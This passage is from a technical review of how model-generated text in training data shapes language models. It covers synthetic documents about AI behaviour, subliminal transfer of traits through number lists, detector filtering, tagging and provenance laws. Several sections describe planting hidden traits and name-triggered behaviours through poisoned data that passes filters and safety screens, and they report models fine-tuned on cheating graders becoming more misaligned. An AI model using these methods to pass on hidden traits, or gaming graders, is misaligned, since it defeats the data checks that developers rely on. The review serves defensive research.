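The documents about good behaviour had by far the most useful effect, which carried over to the textbook questions and largely survived post-training. The effect of the documents about bad behaviour is harder to interpret. Adding them throughout pretraining left the finished model less misaligned than the unfiltered one, possibly because a model that has learned to represent bad behaviour is easier to train away from it. But adding them at the end left it more misaligned, so a developer can't predict the finished model's behaviour just by counting the troubling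 documents in the corpus.

Guessing would produce 50% misaligned choices, so the unfiltered model's 45% may partly reflect uncertainty about what an AI would do. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip, so Tice and colleagues trained each model only once and could not measure how much results vary between runs. That matters little for a drop from 45% to 9%, but it makes differences of a few percentage points unreliable. The test also has a small model choose between two actions, which is much simpler than acting over many steps with real tools.

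Language models wrote the synthetic documents, and the study did not compare them with human-written documents making the same claims. The effect is therefore a reason to check what a text says about AI, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to instil concern for animals, a value that ordinary alignment training largely ignores, in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write a few thousand documents, such as policy reports, that present animal welfare as a normal part of good decisions without telling the reader to care about it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on these documents and another copy on compassionate answers to questions. On a 26-question test of reasoning about animals, the model trained on documents scored 77% and the one trained on answers scored 40%.

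This comparison exaggerates the advantage of documents, because the first model trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also graded the answers, so answers in a style like its own may have scored higher. The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples, whereas the effect of Tice and colleagues' documents about good behaviour survived far more post-training. The amount of training data may explain the difference, since even their late-stage models trained on about 500 million synthetic tokens, roughly 100 times as many as the animal model.

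### How subliminal learning works

In the cases so far, a careful reader or a watermark test could find the cause in the text. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through text that appears to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
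2. A program deletes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The researchers fine-tune a student on about 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student is a copy of the same model without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal in many different ways and count how often it mentions cats.

Cloud and colleagues found that students often took over the preference. Their tests failed when teacher and student had started from different random weights, and they proved a theorem that helps to explain why. A simplified version is short. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. On any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ. One small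 training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by

step = η · Jᵀ J Δ

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the direction of the teacher is

Δ · step = η · |JΔ|²

which is never negative. The student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whether the input concerns cats or numbers. If the student started from different weights, its J would have no fixed relation to Δ, so the argument would not apply. The theorem does not say how far the student moves, or whether the change will be enough to alter its answers.

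Nief and colleagues also summarize work by Schrodi and colleagues on which tokens carry the trait. For most numbers in a list, the model would predict the same next token with or without the instruction about cats, so these tokens carry little information about the trait. At a few positions, the instruction changes the prediction, perhaps from 531 to 537. When Schrodi and colleagues excluded these "divergence tokens" from training, the effect disappeared.

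### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a side effect of a particular way of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, saves memory by leaving a model's original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and training a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

The matrix B has only r columns and A only r rows, and α scales the correction. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, a rank r of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. In the Qwen experiments, transfer was strongest at a middle rank, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It weakened at higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

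The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Qwen's default prompt tells the model that it is Qwen, and the researchers tried replacing it with one about ChatGPT or leaving it empty. These are the shares of answers that mentioned wolves when the teacher had loved wolves and the rank was 32, compared with a baseline of 8.9%:

| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
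|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The two highest figures come from matching training and test prompts. When the prompts did not match, the result depended mostly on the test prompt. The difference between 8.9% and 12.9% is therefore weak evidence that the preference transferred at all. Because the effect depends on the prompts, it is less general than it first seemed, and a test with the wrong prompt could miss a strong preference.

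The title of the study goes too far, however. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer in Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, even when they trained all its weights. They also found it between models with different starting weights, though it was usually much weaker. For each pair of models they trained many students with different settings and counted those that ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student:

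| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

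The last column omits students that showed no clear effect, so the typical gain between different models was even smaller than the figures there. Shared starting weights helped a lot in Pythia, but they were not necessary. Among the OLMo models, they seemed to matter less than a shared pretraining corpus.

Tang and colleagues also showed that part of the hidden signal can be a simple difference in how often each number occurs, like the function-word counts that identify a translation. They replaced every number in the teacher's lists with a random one, keeping only these frequencies. Between 40% and 92% of the transfer survived in Pythia, and between 5% and 36% in OLMo.

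Training data can carry a detectable signal without changing the student. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports a method that approximately recovered the teacher's instruction from the training data even when students did not adopt the trait. Two Llama 3 students, for example, barely changed. Conversely, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

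### Transfer to other tasks and related traits

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, report subliminal learning in seven new tasks that go beyond lists of numbers. The effect therefore seems less likely to be peculiar to numbers, but they still studied preferences for animals, and the teacher and student were still the same Qwen model.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested whether a student might acquire a neighbouring trait instead of the teacher's. They instructed teachers to prefer one of 30 colours, animals or cities, and had them write numbers, chemical symbols, solutions to mathematics problems or computer code. For every possible answer, they calculated

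gain = average of log [p_after(answer) / p_before(answer)]

A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". The teacher's own trait gained the most in 24.7% of cases, compared with about 3% if all 30 traits had been equally likely. In the other 75.3%, some other trait gained more. In more than half of all cases, a trait from the same group as the teacher's, such as another shade of the same colour, gained more than the teacher's own.

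The gain can also reveal changes too small to appear in ordinary answers. If the probability of "green" rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, the gain is 2.3, but the student will still almost never give that answer. This may explain why Zhao and Zhong found a pattern of related traits in Llama 3.1, while Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in the same model when they counted answers. Whether such small shifts matter depends on whether later training amplifies them.

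### Which findings apply to ordinary web text

Tice and colleagues' comparison of filtered and unfiltered text is the most directly relevant, because their models learned from web pages during pretraining. It suggests that descriptions of AI in a corpus can affect a model's choices, although the blocklist removed both human-written and model-generated text.

The experiments on style are less direct, because each student learned from one teacher, whereas a web crawl mixes text from many models. Suppose ten models each wrote 2.4% of a corpus. A quirk unique to one model would appear in at most 2.4% of the text, but a habit common to all ten could appear in 24%. Ordinary web text is therefore more likely to pass on habits that chatbots share, such as a tendency to take neutral positions, than habits specific to one model.

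Web text seems unlikely to cause strong subliminal learning. The largest effects required one teacher, thousands of its answers, matching prompts, and a student with the same base model. A web crawl rarely provides any of these. The risk is greater when a developer uses one version of a model to write fine-tuning data for another version built on the same base. Olmo 3's main teachers came from other developers, so it did not have this problem.

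Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that point to a wider risk, one by Draganov and colleagues and one by Aden-Ali and colleagues. In both, preferences passed between different model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering. Prose can hint at a preference in ways that a list of numbers cannot, so the transfer may have depended on meaning that the filters missed. For someone judging a corpus, how the transfer happened matters less than the filters' failure to stop it.

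### A controlled test for a particular corpus

None of these studies can tell a developer what a particular corpus will do to a particular model. A developer can find out by training several copies of the same base model on different versions of the text:

| Version | Who supplied the content | Who supplied the wording |
|---|---|---|
| A | People | People |
| B | People | The model under suspicion |
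| C | The model under suspicion | The model under suspicion |

Version B is a rewrite of the documents in A, and someone should check that it makes the same claims. Version C covers the same subjects, but the model decides what to say. If y is the rate of some behaviour after training, the total difference splits into two parts:

y_C − y_A = (y_B − y_A) + (y_C − y_B)

The first bracket estimates the effect of the model's wording, including any hidden signal, and the second estimates the effect of its choice of content. If sycophantic answers rise from 10% with A to 11% with B and 19% with C, the developer should look mainly at what the model wrote about, since rewording alone added only one point. Another version written by an unrelated model would show whether the effect is specific to one teacher.

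The test then takes five steps:

1. Match the versions for subject, length, format and number of tokens, and train on each with the same settings. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's unequal token counts show how easily a comparison can become unfair.
2. Repeat the whole procedure, generating new text each time as well as changing the random seed for training. Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the data mattered much more than the one used to train the student.
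3. Choose the behaviours to measure before looking at any results. With 20 behaviours and a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one apparent effect.
4. Test each student with no system prompt, with the prompt from training and with the prompt planned for release. Include related behaviours, and record probabilities as well as written answers.
5. Put every student through the normal post-training and test it again, since Tice and colleagues' results changed considerably at that stage.

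The number of repetitions determines how small an effect the test can find. If the rate of a behaviour varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, and each version has n runs, the standard error of the difference between two versions is

s · √(2/n)

If results vary between runs of the same version with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and each version has five runs, the standard error of the difference between two versions' means is 1.9 points. The difference then has to exceed about 4.4 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With only one run per version, the standard deviation can't be estimated.

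Repeating full pretraining is too expensive for most developers, so they would have to add the text near the end of training. This can exaggerate its effect. In Tice and colleagues' models, tested before post-training, documents about bad behaviour raised the rate of misaligned choices to 74% when they came last, but only to 51% when they were spread throughout.

These evaluations can find only behaviours that someone thought to measure. Egan and colleagues propose a way to look for an unknown trait when the developer still has access to the teacher. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets that the teacher wrote for different tasks, and record the change in the weights each time. A trait that the teacher puts into everything should produce nearly the same change every time, while the skills needed for each task should vary. With Δ̄ as the average change and S as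 the matrix describing how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

u ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 in the direction of a trait, and by 1, 5 and 9 in the direction of a skill. The averages are 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, so a plain average would point mostly to the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and about 0.5 for the skill, so the result points mostly to the trait. The developer can then exaggerate the change in that direction and see which topics appear in the model's output. In the experiments, this recovered the animal preferences without any labels. However, the method always returns some direction, and the developer still has to judge whether it represents an unwanted trait or a skill that all the tasks happened to need.

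## Choosing what to do with model-generated text in a training set

A developer who finds model-generated text in a corpus can remove it, give it less weight, label it, dilute it with human text, or have a model rewrite it and check the result. Developers of translation systems faced a similar choice years earlier with human-translated text, and found that removing it could make a system worse.

### What the direction of translation taught

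A collection of French–English sentence pairs contains some sentences that were first written in French and some that were first written in English. Kurokawa, Goutte and Isabelle (2009), in *Automatic Detection of Translated Text and its Impact on Machine Translation*, separated 4.5 million pairs from the Canadian Parliament by original language and trained phrase-based systems on each part. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how far its word sequences overlap with a human translation. These are the scores for translating original French into English:

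| Training pairs | Number of pairs | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Originally French | 0.9 million | 36.2 |
| Originally English | 3.6 million | 33.7 |
| All | 4.5 million | 36.1 |

Training on a fifth of the data worked as well as training on all of it, because the pairs in that fifth matched the task, with original French as the input and translated English as the output.

Systems of that period also had a separate component, trained only on English text, that learned what fluent English looks like. Lembersky, Ordan and Wintner (2012), in *Language Models for Machine Translation*, found that this component worked better when trained on English translations than on original English, even when there was up to ten times as much original text. This is partly because BLEU rewards a system for sounding like a translator. The same training text could be a poor choice for a model meant to write like a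 native author, so whether a fingerprint counts as a defect depends on what the model is for.

Removal also affects some languages more than others. Lembersky and colleagues cite an estimate that translations make up about 2% of the texts published in English but 20% to 25% in languages such as Albanian, Danish and Hebrew.

Developers often don't know which way a text was translated. Twitto-Shmuel, Ordan and Wintner (2015), in *Statistical Machine Translation with Automatic Identification of Translationese*, tested whether a classifier's guesses could replace that information. When the classifier was trained on the same kind of text, it was 99% accurate, and its guesses worked about as well as the true labels. When it was trained on European Parliament text and applied to Canadian parliamentary text, its accuracy fell to 79%. A French-to-English system trained on the pairs it selected scored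 36.3, compared with 37.3 for pairs that had been translated from French to English and 34.1 for pairs translated the other way. The guesses therefore captured about two-thirds of the benefit of knowing the direction. But training on the whole corpus also gave 37.3, so a developer with a classifier of that accuracy would have done better not to filter the corpus.

### Labeling synthetic text

In back-translation, the machine-made text is the input and a person wrote the output. Earlier researchers had improved the method by deleting and shuffling words in the machine-made input, and they thought the added variety was what helped. Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, suspected that the scrambling simply showed the system which inputs were synthetic. If so, a label should work equally well. They put one reserved token at the start of every machine-made sentence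 and left the human pairs unmarked. The table gives BLEU for translation from English:

| Training data | Into German | Into Romanian | Into French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations only | 32.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Plus unlabeled synthetic pairs | 33.1 | 32.6 | 29.2 |
| Plus scrambled synthetic pairs | 34.7 | 32.0 | 33.8 |
| Plus tagged synthetic pairs | 34.8 | 33.0 | 34.1 |

The most striking results are in the French column, where the same synthetic pairs lowered the score by 3.6 points without a label and raised it by 1.3 points with one. However, the researchers ran each French experiment only once.

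When they added the tag to ordinary test sentences, BLEU fell by 2.9 points, and the share of words that the translation had in common with the source rose from 8.9% to 10.7%, close to the 11.4% in the synthetic pairs. The system had evidently learned the patterns of the synthetic data but reproduced them mostly when the input was tagged.

In other translation work, *No Language Left Behind* (2022) reports that separate tags for different kinds of synthetic data can help further. *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019) trains the system on synthetic pairs first and then on human pairs, instead of labeling them. On Vietnamese and English, its best score was 1.78 points higher than tagging's.

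Labels are less clearly useful for a language model. Caswell and colleagues also tried tagging translation pairs in which the machine had written the output, and the tag made no real difference. A language model pretrained on synthetic textbooks is likewise trained to produce machine-written text. A developer who wants to use labels in pretraining should therefore first compare small models trained on tagged and untagged versions of the data.

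### Keeping synthetic text out of the test set

Any of these treatments can look successful if the test set has the same fingerprint as the training set. This happened in machine translation. The annual WMT competition used to save money by using each test set in both directions, so about half of the "source" sentences were themselves translations. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (Zhang and Toral, 2019) separated the two halves for 17 translation directions over three years. Human raters had scored the output from 0 to 100, and the best system in every direction scored higher on the translated half. The gap was only 0.1 points for Russian to English in 2018, but for English to Turkish in 2017 the best system scored 40 on original English and 65 on translated English. Some system rankings also changed.

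The error affected a famous claim that machine translation from Chinese had become as good as human translation. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) found that human translations were significantly better when the source text was originally written in Chinese, but not when it had been translated from English. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham and Haddow, 2019) recommends leaving such translated source sentences out of test sets.

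For a language model, the equivalent is a test set of human text, ideally written before 2022 and not filtered with the detector used on the training data. If the same detector filters both sets, any human text it wrongly flags is missing from both, and the test can't reveal the loss.

### Removing what a detector flags

Removal stops a model from learning anything from a document, good or bad. With prevalence π, sensitivity s and false-positive rate φ, a filter deletes a share φ of the human text and leaves this share of model-generated text in the corpus:

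π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − φ)]

An open detector measured on English web pages had a sensitivity of about 70% and a false-positive rate of about 5%. If a filter with exactly these rates is applied to a million web pages, a quarter of them model-generated, it deletes 175,000 of the 250,000 model-generated pages and 37,500 of the 750,000 human ones. Of the 787,500 pages that remain, 75,000, or 9.5%, are model-generated.

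The developer could also set a stricter threshold, which might flag 40% of model-generated pages and 0.5% of human ones. The last row of the table shows the original threshold applied to an older collection in which only 2% of pages are model-generated.

| Corpus and threshold | Model-generated pages deleted | Human pages deleted | Model-generated share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% model-generated, loose threshold | 175,000 | 37,500 | 9.5% |
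| 25% model-generated, strict threshold | 100,000 | 3,750 | 16.7% |
| 2% model-generated, loose threshold | 14,000 | 49,000 | 0.6% |

In the older collection, where model-generated text was a small problem to begin with, the filter deletes three and a half human pages for every model-generated one. The strict threshold deletes fewer human pages for each model-generated page it removes, but it leaves more than half of the model-generated pages in place.

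A detector's false-positive rate can also be much higher for some writers than the average suggests. Suppose, with invented rates, that learners of English wrote 10% of the human pages, and that the detector flags 23% of their pages but only 3% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still 5%, but learners lose 17,250 pages, which is 46% of all the human pages deleted, and their share of the human text falls from 10% to 8.1%. The best current detectors do much better on learners' essays than early ones did. But the open detector mentioned above tended to flag bilingual pages, so communities that publish in two languages could lose a lot of text. Writers of formulaic prose, such as legal notices and product descriptions, are also at risk.

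The 75,000 model-generated pages that the filter misses are more likely than the ones it removes to come from recently released models, to be rewrites of human pages, or to be short. The filter therefore removes the most recognizable style, but an unwanted opinion or habit may remain in the pages it misses.

### Down-weighting by detector score

A filter treats a page just above the threshold completely differently from one just below it. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, use the detector's score to decide how often the model sees each text:

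1. A detector gives every text i a probability qᵢ of being model-generated.
2. Each text gets a weight, which depends on a constant b of at least 1:

wᵢ = (1 − qᵢ)ᵇ / Σ(1 − qⱼ)ᵇ

3. A program draws texts at random according to these weights, returning each one to the pool after it is drawn, until it has 1.5 times as many as the pool contains.
4. No text can appear more than ten times.

With b = 1, a text with a score of 0.1 is nine times as likely to be picked on each draw as one with a score of 0.9. With b = 2, it is 81 times as likely. The constant b corrects for a detector that labels text as machine-generated too readily or doesn't separate human from machine-generated text clearly enough.

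Drayson and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million) on Wikipedia text. In every generation, the model wrote continuations of human passages, and these joined an equal number of human articles in the training pool. The final GPT-2 models had lower perplexity on real articles than models trained on the whole pool, by 26% when the models sampled from their unmodified probabilities and by 4% with top-k sampling. For SmolLM2, perplexity was only about 2% lower.

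Training on the resampled data even gave better results than removing every synthetic text with a perfect detector. The researchers take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is useful. The amount of training could also explain the result, because the resampled models trained on about three times as many texts, counting repeats, as the models trained only on human text. A comparison with equal amounts of training would help separate the two explanations.

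Down-weighting keeps more human writing in the corpus than removal does, but it has the same bias. A learner's essay that looks machine-made will rarely be sampled, while an unmistakably human text can appear ten times. Down-weighting also requires running a detector on every document. The evidence comes from fine-tuning very small models, so it doesn't show how the method would work in pretraining.

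### How much synthetic text helps pretraining

Some synthetic text is worth keeping because it makes training more efficient. Kang and colleagues found that, at large data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones needed only a fifth to a tenth as much training to reach the same prediction error as models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training on rephrased pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary ones.

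The best share depended on the kind of text. Kang and colleagues trained about 400 further models with different proportions:

| Kind of synthetic text | Best share of the mixture |
|---|---|
| Pages rephrased in clear, encyclopedic prose | About 30% at every scale tested |
| Pages rephrased as questions and answers | About 50% for small models and datasets, falling toward 30% for larger ones |
| Textbooks generated from keywords | Often under 5% for small models and datasets, rising with scale but generally below the other two |

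The 30% figure is approximate because the proportions they list for this search jump from 20% to 50%. Their ordinary pages came from an unfiltered crawl, and rephrasing repairs badly written pages, so it might help less in a corpus that a developer has already cleaned.

A larger generating model did not necessarily produce better training text. Pages rephrased by a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters were more useful than those from a 3-billion-parameter model, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better, and its encyclopedic rewrites were worse. Rephrasing can therefore be done with a smaller model, which takes less compute.

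Kang and colleagues also counted words and found that the synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the crawl, so the mixture with the lowest prediction error may still lose rare words. They did not test what values the models picked up.

### Why dilution is not always safe

Diluting the model-generated text in a corpus takes a lot of human text. A developer would have to add 1.5 million human-written pages to bring the million pages in the filtering example from 25% model-generated to 10%. Newly crawled pages would not work, since about a quarter of them may be model-generated too. The practical sources are older crawls, books and other text with a known date, and many developers already use these.

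Keeping human text in the training set does not fully protect a model that is repeatedly trained on its own low-temperature samples. In *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on three novels and kept adding its own output to them. Its error on other novels hardly rose when they sampled at a temperature of 1, but rose about 90 times as fast at 0.7. This fits the earlier calculation that accumulation only slows sharpening. As a remedy, they also trained the model on extra samples drawn at a high temperature. This stopped the small model from getting worse but only slowed the decline in GPT-2.

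Dilution can also make an unwanted behaviour stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 lists that contained only numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the same model, Qwen3-8B, on them. This student never answered in German. They then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 harmless ones, written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

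They propose that a model can connect the German habit with either the name or the task, because the two always occur together in the 5,000 lists. The model tends to connect it with the task, so the habit doesn't affect ordinary conversation, where nobody is asking for numbers. In the harmless lists, the task occurs without the habit, which leaves the model to connect the habit with the name, and the name can appear in any conversation.

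A simple regression puts this into a formula. If nₚ is the number of poisoned examples (those from the German teacher) and n꜀ the number of clean ones, the share of the teacher's habit that appears when a prompt contains the name is

L = 1 / [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q · n꜀)]

The number q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constant a describes how strongly training resists connecting the habit with the task, and c describes the same for the name. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean examples, 63% with 5,000 clean examples and 76% with 100,000. If the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones (q = 0), L stays at 3% however many there are.

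The experiments mostly follow this pattern. The effect vanished when the researchers removed the names or replaced the harmless number lists with general instructions. It also appeared with a harmful trait, when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at small tasks, each under a system prompt that asked for a solution that would pass the grading. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the original model. When four-fifths of the examples were instead honest answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate under the grading prompt rose to 15.7%. Under the ordinary prompt it stayed at 4.5%, so a test without the grading prompt would have missed the change.

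Clarke and colleagues built these datasets to produce the effect, and their language experiments only fine-tuned two small models, so nobody knows whether it occurs in pretraining. Adding miscellaneous human pages to a web corpus seems less risky, because they rarely match the suspect text in task and format. The danger is greater in fine-tuning, where a developer may combine answers to similar requests from several teachers, each with its own template. A test on the suspect examples alone can then be falsely reassuring, so the controlled comparison described in the previous section should use the complete mixture.

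The finding also complicates labeling, because a tag that marks synthetic text could itself become a trigger. Caswell and colleagues' system behaved differently when its input contained the tag. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing anything that identifies the source, though they haven't tested this. A reasonable compromise is to keep the label in a separate record, where the developer can use it to select text, and to show it to the model only when an experiment has found a benefit. Users shouldn't be able to type any tag that the model is shown, and the developer should test the finished model with that tag.

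### Rewriting and verifying

Rewriting can repair a text without discarding its content. In the translation experiments described earlier, models wrote more naturally after researchers polished the reference translations in the fine-tuning data. But when a model rewrites a human page, it replaces the author's wording with its own, so the page gains the model's fingerprint. Rewriting everything with a single model might remove differences between sources that could act as triggers, while making the whole corpus sound alike.

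Verification means keeping only the texts that pass a check. A program can run code or compare a mathematical answer with the known result, and a reader or another model can check a summary against its source. If the generating model writes text x with probability p(x) and the check accepts it with probability a(x), the accepted text follows

p_new(x) ∝ p(x) · a(x)

A good check makes a(x) small for errors, but it can't bring back anything the model never writes. The check can also narrow the text further. If a model solves a problem by method A 90% of the time and by method B 10%, and the checker accepts every correct solution by A but only half of the correct solutions by B because they look unusual, B's share falls to about 5%. The filter for conventional English in the retraining experiments narrowed the text in a similar way.

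Because true text can still pass on unwanted habits and opinions, someone has to check for those separately.

### Provenance records and marking laws

All five treatments work better when the developer knows where a text came from. For text that the developer generates, this record is easy to make and should include the model and its version, the base model it was built on, the prompt, the temperature and other sampling settings, the source document, the date, and the checks the text passed. The temperature shows how far sampling sharpened the text, and the base model shows whether hidden traits could pass easily from teacher to student. For crawled pages, the most useful entry is the date of the earliest crawl that contains the same text, since text from 2019 was almost certainly written by a person.

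Governments have begun to require marks that could supply some of this information. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, with extra time for systems already on the market. It exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied, so a lightly polished page may carry no mark. Publishers must also tell readers when a model wrote text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

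China's labeling measures have been in force since September 1, 2025. They require a visible label on model-generated text in many services and a hidden label identifying the provider in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn readers about content they suspect is model-generated. A provider can leave off the visible label at a user's request if it keeps a record of the request for at least six months.

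These rules exist to inform readers, and many of the marks they require never reach a training set. Metadata disappears when somebody copies a paragraph into another page, and the software that extracts the main text from a crawled page may discard visible labels along with the menus, so corpus builders should save any marks before they clean the pages. A watermark in the word choice can survive copying, but corpus builders still need a way to read it. A mark is good evidence that a model was involved, but they can't take its absence as evidence that a person wrote the text.

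### Choosing by training stage and aim

Protecting diversity and protecting alignment can call for opposite treatments. The synthetic documents about well-behaved AI in Tice and colleagues' experiment made models choose better actions, but a filter that protects diversity by removing model-generated text would target them. A corpus written entirely by people can also be full of claims that a developer would not want a model to absorb. Detector scores are therefore relevant to protecting diversity but provide almost no information about how a text will affect alignment.

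| Stage | To protect diversity | To protect alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on crawled pages | Estimate the share first. Remove only clear cases, with a very low false-positive rate, or down-weight them. Keep older text. | Review what the text claims about AI and disputed subjects, whoever wrote it. |
| Pretraining on text made for the purpose | Start near 30% for rephrased pages and much lower for generated textbooks. Avoid low temperatures. Count rare words in the whole mixture. | Record the teacher and prompt. Train a small model on the complete mixture and test its behaviour. |
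| The last part of pretraining | Try placing human text after synthetic text. | Review documents closely, because late ones can have a stronger effect. Test again after post-training. |
| Fine-tuning | Compare answers across the whole set, and use several teachers or human writers. | Avoid a teacher that has unwanted traits, above all one with the same base model. Standardize templates. Test with and without each source's prompt. |
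| Preference training | Include pairs in which the better answer is the less typical one. | Check whether preferred answers consistently take one side. |
| Evaluation | Use dated human text that the training filter has not touched. | Test for chosen behaviours under several prompts, including any tags used in training. |
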